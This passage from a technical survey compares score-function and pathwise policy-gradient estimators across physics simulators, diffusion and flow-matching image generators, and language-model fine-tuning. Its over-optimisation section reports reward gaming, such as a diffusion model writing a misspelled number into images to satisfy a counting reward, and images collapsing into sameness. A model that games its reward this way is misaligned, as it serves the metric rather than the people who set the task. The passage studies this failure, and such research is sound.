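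Group baselines have a further problem in tasks with several turns. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains language models in conversation, proves under simplifying assumptions that a baseline shared across a group adds variance compared with one that depends on the state of the conversation. The extra variance grows with the difference between the two baselines, as in the formula of Greensmith and colleagues. If one conversation is going well and another badly, a shared baseline credits every later reply in the good conversation and penalises every later reply in the bad one.

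A baseline affects more than variance. *CoRPO* (2025), a paper on a modified version of GRPO, cites a 2022 result by Mei and colleagues that reducing variance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a policy-gradient method to converge. On this account, a baseline mainly controls how aggressively each update changes the policy. This fits Williams's example of a policy that can settle on the worse answer when all rewards are positive.

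### The slope of the reward is still missing

A baseline changes the number that multiplies the score function, but it adds no information about how a slightly different output would change the reward. In the robot's target task, with an aim of 1 and a target at 3, subtracting the mean reward, −5, reduces the variance of the score-function estimate from 87 to 42. The best constant baseline, −7, reduces it to 38, still far above the pathwise estimate's 4.

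For example, a throw that lands at 0.5 earns −6.25, which is better than the best baseline by an advantage of 0.75. Because the advantage is positive and the throw fell half a unit short of the aim, the update moves the aim back, away from the target. The slope of the reward at 0.5 points towards the target, but the score-function estimator never uses it.

When the robot throws 1,000 balls and learns only the total distance, the best constant baseline is the mean total distance, which still leaves the gradient estimate for each aim with a variance of 1,001.

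## Experiments in physics simulators

A physics simulator calculates a robot's motion in short time steps from the forces its motors apply. In a differentiable simulator, automatic differentiation can also calculate how the outcome would change if any of those forces changed slightly. A trainer can then estimate the gradient of a policy's expected reward in two ways. The score-function estimator uses only the total reward of each simulated attempt, while the pathwise estimator backpropagates through the physics.

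To compare the two estimators fairly, Suh and colleagues gave both the same random noise in the robot's actions, because noise smooths a jagged reward and could otherwise have favoured one of them. They also checked the simulator's derivatives by confirming that the two estimates agreed on a one-step version of each task.

Simulator experiments measure what a trainer loses by ignoring available derivatives. They cannot measure this for text or human ratings, which provide no such derivatives. They also cannot show whether a reward model's derivatives would be a good guide to what people prefer. Simulated rewards are easy to obtain and consistent, unlike human ratings, so the sample counts below do not apply to human feedback.

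### Long simulations and chaos

The pathwise gradient of a long simulation contains a product of derivatives, one for each time step. A small disturbance that grows by an average of 1.4% per step is about a million times larger after 1,000 steps, while one that shrinks by 1.4% per step almost disappears. Suh and colleagues credit Metz and colleagues (2021) with observing that modest derivatives at each step can multiply into an enormous one in a chaotic system. The gradient of the average reward can still be moderate, because huge positive and negative estimates cancel. When Suh and colleagues simulated a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, the variance of the pathwise estimate overtook that of the score-function estimate as the simulation got longer.

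Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) had encountered the same problem in *PIPPS* when training a controller to swing a pole upright on a moving cart. The controller practised in a learned model that predicted many possible motions of the cart, called particles. When they shifted the policy's parameters in one direction, the variance of the pathwise gradient became about 400,000 times larger. They calculated that an accurate gradient there would take about 400 million particles. The total cost varied so erratically with the cart's state that its local slope gave almost no information about the overall trend. Their score-function estimators, which use the cost's values instead of its slope, were accurate with a few hundred particles.

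These estimators were not entirely black-box. They needed derivatives of the model's predicted probabilities because the policy was deterministic and the randomness came from the model's predictions.

Parmas and colleagues also combined the two gradients in a method called total propagation. Working backwards from the last time step, it averages the two gradients at each step, giving more weight to the less noisy one, and passes the result to the step before. It can therefore use pathwise derivatives over short stretches even when they are useless over the whole simulation. The table shows how often each method learned the task in 100 repetitions. The cart-pole results are for a cost based on the pole's angle.

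| Task | Pathwise | Score-function | Total propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 1/100 of the standard noise variance | 69% | 57% | 82% |
| Cart-pole, standard noise | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Cart-pole, 16 times the standard noise variance | 11% | 45% | 40% |
| Unicycle balancing, low noise | 80% | 47% | 94% |

The score-function estimator did worse than the pathwise estimator when there was little noise, because the particles' costs were then nearly the same, as with the ball-throwing robot's more accurate throws.

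### Short windows with a critic

A simple way to stop the product of derivatives from exploding is to make it shorter. Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, did this for simulated walking robots. On a humanoid task with 1,000 steps, they found that the full pathwise gradient had a length of more than a million. Their method, Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC), normally backpropagates through only 32 steps at a time and uses a critic to estimate the reward that will follow. For a window of h steps, it maximises

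r₀ + γ · r₁ + … + γ^(h−1) · r_{h−1} + γ^h · V(s_h)

where γ is the discount and V(s_h) is the critic's value for the state at the end of the window. The next window starts from that state, but no derivative passes from one window to the other.

SHAC differentiates the critic as well as the simulated rewards, so an error in the critic's slope biases the gradient, unlike an error in a baseline. But the critic also gives a smooth approximation of a jagged long-term reward, including the jumps when a robot falls and the attempt ends early.

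The largest gain was on a humanoid controlled by 152 simulated muscles. SHAC took about 35 minutes and 1.7 million simulation steps to reach a reward that took PPO more than 10 hours and 382 times as many steps. After an hour and a half, SHAC's policy earned twice the reward of the best policy from PPO or Soft Actor-Critic, another standard reinforcement-learning method. Xu and colleagues averaged five runs per method on the same type of hardware and tuned each method's settings.

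The saving in time was smaller than the saving in steps because each step took longer. The backward pass through the simulator took about twice as long as the simulation itself. On a simple cart-pole task, PPO was competitive with SHAC in training time and learned faster at the start. The large gain on the muscle task fits the earlier calculation for a robot that throws many balls and is told only their total distance.

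SHAC's critic and its short windows both mattered. Without the critic, SHAC did not learn a reasonable policy on any of the four main tasks, because it ignored everything after the window. On Ant, a four-legged robot, windows of 16 and 32 steps worked best among lengths from 4 to 128. Backpropagation through 128-step windows without a critic produced an Ant that leaned forward and stood still.

A follow-up paper, *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025), left out another part of the gradient, the effect of an early action on what the policy observes later and therefore on its later actions. The researchers did this by changing one line of SHAC's code. Even with this incomplete gradient, performance on tasks with low-dimensional observations was comparable to SHAC's in tests with five random seeds.

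The 382-fold reduction depends on a task designed to have useful derivatives. Xu and colleagues wrote every reward as a differentiable function and used smoothed models of contact and friction.

### Samples that agree and are wrong

Collisions can cause errors in the pathwise estimator even in short simulations. A ball thrown slightly too low hits a wall, while one thrown slightly higher clears it and lands far beyond. The distance jumps between the two throws, and the estimator misses the jump's contribution to the gradient, as it did with the robot's step reward. Many simulators replace such jumps with steep but continuous ramps. This makes the estimator unbiased, but may not help in practice.

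Suh and colleagues explain why using a random variable that equals 1/β with probability β and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1 for any β. Suppose β is 0.001 and a trainer draws 100 samples. About 90% of such batches contain only zeros, so the estimated mean and the sample variance are both 0, although the variable's true variance is 1/β − 1, or 999. Most of the other batches contain a single 1,000 and give an estimate of 10. The average over many batches is correct, but no batch of 100 gives an estimate close to 1. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias".

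The ball-throwing robot shows how a steep reward produces such a variable. Suppose the reward rises from 0 to 1 along a ramp 0.01 wide, centred on the line, and the robot's throws are also centred on the line, with a standard deviation of 1. About 0.4% of throws land on the ramp, where the slope is 100, and the slope is zero elsewhere. The true gradient is 0.40. In two-thirds of batches of 100 throws, no ball lands on the ramp, so the pathwise estimate is exactly 0. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 25,000 throws with the pathwise estimator and about 210 with the score-function estimator.

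Simulated friction has the same problem. Friction reverses direction when a sliding object does, and simulators usually spread this reversal over a small range of speeds. A narrower range is more realistic, but it makes the large derivatives less frequent and even larger.

Suh and colleagues compared the estimators on several small tasks with collisions or friction. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, later reran these experiments using the original code. The table gives the original results, but the number of samples per gradient comes from the rerun, which changed some of the original settings.

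| Task | Samples | Pathwise estimator | Score-function estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw a ball as far as possible past a wall | 50 | Stuck where the reward is flat | Found the best throw |
| Hit a pivoting bar with a ball to transfer as much momentum as possible | 50 | Overshot, so that the ball missed the bar | Settled on a safe, effective hit |
| Push one block with another, soft contact | 100 or 3 | Better | Worse |
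| Push one block with another, stiff contact | 10 | Worse | Better |
| Move one object by friction with another | 100 or 5 | Faster at first, then deteriorated | Kept improving |
| Bounce a ball to a target with a paddle | 1,000 | Missed many balls | Learned to return them |

The pushing tasks ran for 200 time steps and modeled contact as a spring, with a stiffness of 10 in the soft version and 1,000 in the stiff one. Stiff contact makes the pathwise gradients large and variable, but the reward has no jump. The paddle task also ran for 200 steps, and its policy had only 21 parameters.

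On tasks with discontinuities, the two estimators led to different final policies, so more training with the pathwise estimator would not have closed the gap. Suh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why score-function methods have solved physical tasks on which pathwise methods struggled.

### Combining the estimators

A trainer who can compute both gradients does not have to choose one. If g₁ is the pathwise estimate and g₀ the score-function estimate, a mixed estimate is

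g = α · g₁ + (1 − α) · g₀

with α between 0 and 1. If the two estimates are independent and have variances V₁ and V₀, the variance of the mixture is α² · V₁ + (1 − α)² · V₀. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best weight:

α* = V₀ / (V₀ + V₁)

This is inverse-variance weighting, the rule that Parmas and colleagues used in total propagation. In the robot's target task, the pathwise variance is 4 and the score-function variance, with the mean reward as baseline, is 42. The best α is therefore 0.91, which gives the mixture a variance of 3.65, slightly lower than the pathwise estimate's 4.

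In practice, the trainer has to measure the variances from the same small batch. If every pathwise sample on the steep ramp is 0, the measured V₁ is 0 and the rule sets α to 1, which gives all the weight to the pathwise estimate even though that estimate is wrong.

Suh and colleagues therefore add a safeguard. Let B be the distance between the two estimates, ε a bound on the likely error of the score-function estimate, and γ the largest error the trainer will accept. (This γ is not the discount.) The rule is:

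- If ε is larger than γ, use only the score-function estimate.
- Otherwise, use α* if α* · B is at most γ − ε.
- If α* · B is larger than that, reduce α to (γ − ε)/B.

Suppose the pathwise estimate on the ramp is 0, the score-function estimate is 0.4, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.2. Inverse-variance weighting would set α to 1 and return 0. The safeguard reduces α to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the mixture is 0.3. Suh and colleagues prove that if ε is a valid bound, the error of the mixture is at most γ. They calculate ε partly from an educated guess about the largest possible deviation, and they acknowledge that this method is not fully rigorous.

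The mixed estimator selected the better gradient in both versions of the pushing task and converged slightly faster than the score-function estimator on the friction and paddle tasks.

### The 2026 reassessment

Onoda and colleagues confirmed that the pathwise estimator and inverse-variance weighting fail on the tasks with jumps. They also found two weaknesses in the safeguard. It compares the pathwise estimate with the score-function estimate, which is very noisy in small batches. The bound ε then exceeds γ, and the rule discards the pathwise estimate when its low variance would be most useful. With three samples per update on the soft pushing task, for example, the safeguard used the score-function estimate and progressed more slowly than the pathwise estimator.

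The value of γ also needed tuning for each task, and the settings in the rerun ranged from 0.005 to at least 10 million. Part of this range reflects the different scales of the tasks' gradients, but the best value also changed with the number of samples.

Their alternative, Discontinuity Detection Composite Gradient (DDCG), looks for a mismatch between the rewards and their slopes. If rewards vary widely between samples, a smooth reward function must have either a substantial average slope or slopes that differ. Using a quadratic approximation of the reward, they derive the test

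variance of slopes + allowance ≥ 2(1 − c) · (variance of rewards)/σ² − 2 · (average slope)²

where the allowance covers error in the measured variance, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and c sets how far the reward may depart from a quadratic. DDCG uses inverse-variance weighting if the samples pass and only the score-function estimate if they fail.

On the steep ramp, half the rewards are about 0 and half about 1, so their variance is 0.25. With c = 0.3 and all the sampled slopes equal to 0, the right-hand side is 0.35. The left-hand side is 0 apart from the allowance, so the test detects the problem. If the reward is instead the distance past the line, the slopes are all 1 and the variance of the rewards is 1, so the right-hand side is −0.6 and the samples pass the test.

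With c fixed at 0.3, DDCG matched or outperformed the earlier safeguard on all the reruns, and values of c from 0.1 to 0.9 gave almost the same results on the optimisation tasks. Onoda and colleagues also compared the precision of the statistics behind the two tests for a linear reward with d random inputs. The earlier safeguard needed about (d + 1)/2 times as many samples for the same precision. For 128 inputs, their simulation gave a ratio of 65.5, close to the predicted 64.5. They caution that this does not imply the same improvement in the gradient or in training.

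The robot-control experiments tested a different method, IVW-H, which has no test for jumps. It calculates a separate inverse-variance weight for each time step and action component, using the spread across parallel simulations. A noisy derivative for one joint at one moment therefore doesn't reduce the weight of the others. The method needs no additional simulation.

The benchmarks were CartPole, Ant and the one-legged robot Hopper. To make collisions harsher, Onoda and colleagues made contacts in Ant 10 times stiffer than in earlier work, and contacts in Hopper 50 times stiffer. They also tested GIPPO, a version of PPO that uses simulator gradients.

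| Method | CartPole | Ant, stiff contact | Hopper, stiff contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function only | Worst | Poor | Better than pathwise only |
| Pathwise only | Good | Poor | Worse than score-function only |
| GIPPO | Good | Similar to inverse-variance weighting | Failed to learn |
| Inverse-variance weighting | Good | Good | Good |
| Safeguard of Suh and colleagues | Good | Similar to inverse-variance weighting | Good |
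| IVW-H | Good | Best | Best |

With the original contact stiffness, IVW-H matched or slightly improved on ordinary inverse-variance weighting.

### Bias or variance?

Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance, rather than bias at jumps, is the main obstacle on these robot benchmarks. They varied the safeguard's parameter γ from 10 to 1 million on Ant and Hopper, and no setting beat plain inverse-variance weighting. Some setting should have done so if hidden errors in the pathwise gradient had been holding back training.

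The disagreement with Suh and colleagues is partly about terminology. An estimator's average squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. On a steep continuous ramp, the pathwise estimator has no bias, so all its error is variance, including what Suh and colleagues call empirical bias. Only a true jump makes the estimator biased in the strict sense. When the variance shows up in a batch, inverse-variance weighting reduces the influence of the bad gradient. If the batch misses the rare large derivatives, the trainer needs a separate test.

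The robot results are indirect evidence that batches usually provide enough information on these benchmarks. Onoda and colleagues had already shown that the safeguard works poorly when the score-function estimate is noisy, so it may have failed to help on Ant and Hopper because it missed hidden errors, not because there were none. They did not run DDCG, their more reliable detector, on the robot tasks. An independent replication would be useful because Parmas, who supervised the reassessment, also helped introduce inverse-variance weighting for these gradients in 2018.

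The choice of tasks also matters. Suh and colleagues designed several tasks around a jump, such as the difference between hitting a bar and missing it. In walking tasks like those used for SHAC, smoothed contact forces remove many of the jumps, and a robot makes many small contacts rather than a single decisive one. Variance is probably the main problem in such tasks, while bias matters more when a single hit or miss determines most of the reward.

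## Experiments on image generators

Some rewards for image generators come from neural networks that predict how people would rate a picture. Researchers can therefore test whether following such a network's gradient produces images that people like, which physics simulators do not allow. A picture, unlike a sentence, can change by a tiny amount, so the gradient leads towards other pictures the model could make.

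### Denoising as a chain of random draws

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many steps. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, give the basic idea: training corrupts real images with noise, and the network learns to undo the corruption. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, x_T, and applies the network T times, often 50, with a text prompt as a guide, until a clean image, x₀, remains. In the standard version, each step computes a slightly cleaner image, μ_θ(x_t), and adds a little fresh noise:

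x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t) + σ_t · ε

The standard deviation σ_t follows a fixed schedule. Each new image is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the network's output, so its log-probability has an exact formula. The score function of one step is (x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t))/σ_t² times the derivative of μ_θ with respect to the parameters. The equation also keeps the noise separate from the parameters, as the pathwise estimator requires, and every operation in the network is differentiable. If the reward is differentiable too, a trainer can use either the score-function estimator or the pathwise estimator.

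### DDPO

Many different chains of noisy images can end in the same picture, so nobody can compute the probability of the finished picture exactly. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by treating each denoising step as an action. The reward arrives only when the image is complete, and it multiplies the score functions of all the steps:

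∇J(θ) = E[R(x₀) · Σ ∇log π_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)]

The log-probability of the denoising steps is a sum over those steps, just as the log-probability of a language model's reply is a sum over its tokens. Black and colleagues call the method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). One version makes a single update from every 256 images. A second version makes four, using the likelihood-ratio correction for reused samples and PPO's clipping. It learned slightly faster. Both versions subtract each prompt's running mean reward from the reward and divide by a running standard deviation.

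Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator, with several rewards:

- **File size.** The program saves the image as a JPEG and rewards a small file or, in a separate task, a large one.
- **Aesthetic score.** A small model, which its developers fitted to 176,000 human ratings, scores the image from 1 to 10.
- **Match to the prompt.** LLaVA, a model that takes images and text as input, describes the image in words, and a second program measures how closely the description matches the prompt.

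Of the three rewards, only the aesthetic score is easy to differentiate. File size is a whole number of bytes, and the third reward is computed using generated text.

DDPO raised all of these rewards. When rewarded for small files, the model dropped backgrounds and smoothed what remained. When rewarded for large files, it added sharp edges and fine noise. On the file-size and aesthetic tasks, Black and colleagues also tested reward-weighted regression, which retrains the model on its own images and gives more weight to those with high rewards. DDPO did better with the same number of reward queries.

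Some prompts in the third task were very hard for the original model, which never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably not have helped, because there were no successes to reward. The model improved on it because training on other animals and activities updated the same network. The gains also carried over to activities outside the training set, such as taking an exam.

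### Backpropagating through the sampler

Two groups published the pathwise alternative later in 2023. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp. In both methods, the trainer generates an image, rates it with a differentiable reward model, and backpropagates from the rating through the denoising steps. Both mainly use a sampler that draws noise only at the start.

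Memory is the first difficulty, because backpropagation needs the network's intermediate values from every step. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one image at a time takes about 20 GB, so a chain of 50 steps would take about 1 TB. They first froze the original network and trained small added matrices (LoRA), which cut the trainable parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and the memory to about 500 GB. They then used gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the values and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This reduced the memory to 15 GB, which fits on a single GPU, but roughly doubled the computation per training step. DDPO does not need the whole chain in memory, because it treats the intermediate images as fixed samples and can backpropagate through each step separately.

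The second difficulty is the product of derivatives that also troubled long physics simulations. Suppose an image were a single brightness value, and each step multiplied it by a and added θ. The derivative of the final brightness with respect to θ would be

1 + a + a² + … + a⁴⁹

The sum is 5 if a is 0.8 and about 1,160 if a is 1.1, with nearly all of the larger sum coming from the early steps. A trainer can instead run the backward pass through only the last K steps, which keeps only the first K terms. With K = 1, the derivative is 1 for both values of a, which has the right sign. In a real network, however, the discarded terms can point in quite different directions, so truncation biases the gradient.

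Clark and colleagues found that the bias was worth accepting. The table shows their results with Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model that predicts which images people would prefer for a prompt.

| Training method | Steps in the backward pass | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | – | 0.270 |
| DRaFT | 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT | 30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT | 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT | 5 | 0.350 |
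| DRaFT | 1 | 0.347 |
| ReFL | 1 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-LV | 1 | 0.354 |

The paper attributes the poor results at high K to exploding gradients. This explanation is supported by the fact that strictly limiting the gradient's length helped the 50-step version substantially but made almost no difference with K = 1. For K above 30, the gradient was nearly at right angles to the one-step gradient. Training only on the last step still changed the whole process, because the same network performs every step. The images changed little unless the new parameters were used for at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

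ReFL, an earlier method by another group, stops sampling at a random step near the end, predicts the clean image in one jump, and backpropagates only through that jump. DRaFT-LV reduces the variance of the one-step gradient. It adds the last step's small amount of noise back to a finished image, removes it with the network, rates the result, and repeats this with new noise, so each generated image supplies several gradients. With two repetitions, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT at K = 1 and used about 10% more computation.

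Prabhudesai and colleagues, by contrast, found that short windows scored lower than windows of random length. When they backpropagated through all 50 steps every time, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training prompts. They therefore drew the window length K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. After 100 passes, this gave an average HPSv2 score of 3.30, compared with 3.14 for K = 10 and 2.91 for K = 1. They argue that early steps settle an image's content and late steps its details, so a short window may neglect the content.

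AlignProp's scores appear to be on a scale ten times that of Clark and colleagues, since the untrained models score 2.74 and 0.270 respectively. If so, DRaFT at K = 1 reached the equivalent of 3.47, more than AlignProp's best. The base models, prompts and amount of training differ, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better, but it does make a general ceiling near 2.91 for K = 1 unlikely. The best value of K probably depends on the learning rate and other settings.

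### Head-to-head results

Both groups compared their methods with DDPO and reported large savings.

| Pathwise method | Base model | Reward | Reported advantage over DDPO | Unit | Source of the DDPO results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Aesthetic score | More than 200 times faster | Reward queries | New runs by a DDPO developer |
| AlignProp | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Several | 25 times more data-efficient | Images | DDPO's official code, run by the AlignProp team |
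| AlignProp | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2 | 48 minutes instead of about 23 hours | Time on four A100 GPUs | DDPO's official code, run by the AlignProp team |

Clark and colleagues asked for the new runs because the original DDPO code had a bug in its aesthetic reward. In the corrected runs, DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 queries. Clark and colleagues describe DRaFT as more than 200 times faster, but the accompanying comparison measures sample efficiency, not running time.

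The AlignProp timing is more useful to someone paying for hardware, since both methods ran on the same GPUs with the same batch size. But it measures the time to reach an HPSv2 score of 2.8, only slightly above the untrained model's 2.74, and a different target could give a different ratio. After 100 passes through the training prompts, DDPO had reached 2.87 and AlignProp 3.30. On the aesthetic reward, DDPO improved from 5.73 to 7.18 and AlignProp from 5.73 to 8.94. AlignProp's advantage was slightly larger for animals that were not in the training prompts.

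People also preferred AlignProp's images. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared models trained with the HPSv2 reward model, collecting 500 responses for each question. Raters chose AlignProp over the original Stable Diffusion 79% of the time for image quality and 66% of the time for match to the prompt. They chose it over DDPO 82% and 64% of the time, respectively. The gradient of this reward model was therefore a useful guide to human preferences, at least for a limited amount of training. DDPO did poorly partly because its reward had risen so little.

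Developers of the pathwise methods ran or commissioned all of these comparisons, and rewards with derivatives suit those methods. File size has no derivative. DDPO could use it directly as a reward, but the pathwise methods needed a substitute. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable form and rewarded a small difference between the image and its compressed copy, which is related to file size but not identical to it. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a network to predict the JPEG reward and differentiated that network.

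### Over-optimised images

With enough training, high rewards no longer indicate good images. Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT and the methods they compared with it first improved the images, then produced images that were all very similar. The aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as an input, so it cannot penalise a model that draws much the same picture for every animal. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the predictor's units did not prevent this. Rewarding differences between images restored some variety but lowered the aesthetic score.

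Scoring a model with a reward it wasn't trained on gives a rough measure of overfitting to the reward. DRaFT at K = 1 raised HPSv2 from 0.270 to 0.347 when it trained on HPSv2 directly, but only to 0.288 when it trained on PickScore, another model of human preferences. That is about a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly, which means much of what raises one score is specific to that score. Scaling down the LoRA matrices after training, which moves the model partway back to the original, reduced the overfitting more than stopping early or penalising drift during training.

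Score-function training has the same problem. Training DDPO to produce large files eventually turned pictures into noise. When Black and colleagues rewarded the correct number of animals, the model began to write the number into the image instead. One picture had the text "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA counted six. Black and colleagues also trained DDPO on one preference model and scored the images with the aesthetic predictor. For one of four prompts, that score began to fall within 25,000 queries.

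The objective itself explains much of this loss of variety. Expected reward is highest when the policy always produces the top-rated image, so either estimator would remove variety if it optimised perfectly. A pathwise method approaches that optimum sooner. Researchers would need to compare diversity at equal reward to find out whether it also loses more variety along the way. The DRaFT and AlignProp comparisons instead fix the amount of training, and AlignProp's aesthetic score of 8.94 is well above any that DDPO reached.

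A method can use the reward's gradient without maximising the reward alone. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) describes a method that uses the gradient but aims to sample images in proportion to a target that combines the reward with the original model. It reports a better trade-off between speed, diversity and closeness to the original model. Adjoint Matching, also from 2024, has a similar target. It carries the reward's gradient back along the sampling path and trains the network to match the resulting correction at each step.

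### Flow-matching models

Many newer image generators use flow matching. The network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move towards a clean one, and the sampler follows it in small steps. The starting noise and the prompt therefore determine the image. The pathwise estimator still works, but the individual steps are no longer random, so they have no score function.

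Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method, restores the randomness. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) explains that the method adds noise to each denoising step, along with a correction that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. Each step is then a draw from a bell curve again, and GRPO can compare 24 images generated from the same prompt. To save time, training uses 10 denoising steps per image instead of the 40 used by the finished model.

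One of Flow-GRPO's rewards comes from GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the right objects. The program gives credit for the number of each object, its colour and its position relative to another object, and the position credit is all or nothing. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 63% to 95% and the accuracy of written text in images from 59% to 92%. Training for written text also used a reward that checks discrete characters.

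Later score-function methods are faster. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reported results for these methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Flow-GRPO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in 5,600 training steps, while TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.97 in 3,800. AWM matched Flow-GRPO on three rewards and was 8 to 24 times faster. That speedup is about as large as AlignProp's advantage over DDPO in 2023, so the 2023 ratio is a poor guide to the current gap.

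Researchers have also applied pathwise methods to the same models. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) tests them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two FLUX models, the newer of which has 9 billion parameters. The researchers re-implemented four competing methods, including ReFL and DRaFT-LV, from the original papers. They trained on a newer version of HPSv2 and also scored the images with four reward models not used in training, which guards against some over-optimisation. All four competing methods use the reward's gradient, so the experiment compares pathwise methods with each other but not with Flow-GRPO.

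*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares its own method, which uses differences in reward between images, with Flow-GRPO at roughly equal reward. Both methods can work from reward values alone. Flow-GRPO's images drifted further in style, and grid-like artefacts came and went during training. The researchers attribute this to Flow-GRPO's noisier updates, which make random changes to the model that are unrelated to the reward. On their account, noisy updates can degrade images because more of these changes accumulate before the model reaches a given reward. When the reward was a vision-language model's judgement of whether the image fitted the caption, Flow-GRPO could not reach the other method's score.

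The same researchers tested whether using the reward's exact gradient would help further. On two of the scores they report, Flow-GRPO got 71.1 and 79.6. A version of their method that compares images generated from the same starting noise got 81.1 and 84.0, and a version that uses the exact gradient got 81.5 and 83.7. Most of the improvement in this experiment came without differentiating the reward.

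## Experiments on language models

Someone training a language model usually can't choose between the two estimators, as they could with an image generator, because the derivative of a rating can't pass through a sampled word. A reply of 100 tokens also involves 100 random choices and often gets a single reward, so the gradient estimate should be very noisy. Experiments are needed to determine whether this noise hinders training.

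### Does the noise matter in practice?

In 2024 most developers used PPO to train language models on human preferences. Raising PPO's λ setting from 0 to 1 takes the advantage estimate from relying heavily on the critic to being unbiased but noisier.

Ahmadian and colleagues questioned whether language models need this trade-off. They fine-tuned two open models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B, on the TL;DR summarisation dataset and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). Reward models trained on roughly 100,000 human comparisons per dataset supplied the ratings. When they trained Llama-7B on HH with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, the unbiased setting (λ = 1) reached the highest reward and each reduction in λ lowered it, because the critic's errors did more harm than the noise it removed.

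The table compares whole methods by the percentage of replies that GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred to a reference reply from the dataset. The last column gives the average length of the Llama model's replies on HH.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Reply length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
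| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Policy gradient with λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Direct preference optimization | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

RLOO with four answers beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. The 32-point gap is somewhat suspect because the PPO model's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens. Its training may have gone wrong, in which case the gap reflects poor tuning as well as the choice of estimator. The gap on TL;DR is more reliable.

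Variance still matters in these results. RLOO with two answers beat the running-average baseline by 3.5 to 9.7 points, although both methods are unbiased. Part of that gain comes from a better baseline and part from generating more answers, both of which reduce variance. The experiments are evidence against accepting bias to reduce variance, but they don't weaken the case for better baselines.

PPO's clipping also mattered little. It affected fewer than 5% of the loss terms on average, and removing it slightly improved the reward.

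Ahmadian and colleagues also tested the effect of noisy rewards, which matters because human ratings are often inconsistent. They added random noise to the reward model's scores and compared RLOO with RAFT, a method that retrains the language model on the highest-scoring answer in each group. RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's at the two larger noise levels. A random error can change which answer scores highest, and RAFT then trains on the wrong one. RLOO uses a score-function estimate, in which such errors average out over many answers.

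The study is limited because it used GPT-4 in place of human judges and trained with contexts of only 512 tokens. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens per answer, and gradient noise grew with length in the measurements on Qwen2.5-7B described earlier. The token-level baseline that raised mathematics scores in 2026 also suggests that variance still hurts performance on longer answers.

### What pretraining contributes

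Earlier attempts to train text generators with REINFORCE often failed. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to random or weak starting points. A pretrained model has a large vocabulary but gives nearly all the probability at each step to a few tokens, so they think it has few realistic choices and damaging updates are rare.

A rough calculation helps to judge this explanation. Measured at the network's output, the average squared length of one token's score function is

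1 − Σ π(v)²

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. If 50,000 tokens are equally likely, this is almost exactly 1. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, it is 0.18. For a reward of a given size, concentrating the probability therefore cuts the noise from each token about fivefold. That helps, but it is far less than the reduction in the number of choices would suggest.

The larger benefit of pretraining is probably that the model's replies already differ in quality, so it can learn from their ratings. An untrained network writes gibberish, which gives a rater no reason to prefer one reply to another.

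Concentrating probability on a few replies can also hurt learning, because a good reply with a very low probability rarely appears in the samples. A strong starting point helps only if good replies are already likely.

### Ratings that are nearly equal

The noise in a gradient estimate falls as the trainer collects more samples. But even with unlimited samples, the true gradient can be close to zero while the policy is still bad.

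Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a limit on the gradient for a single prompt. With rewards between −1 and 1,

size of gradient ≤ 6 · L · C · STD^(2/3)

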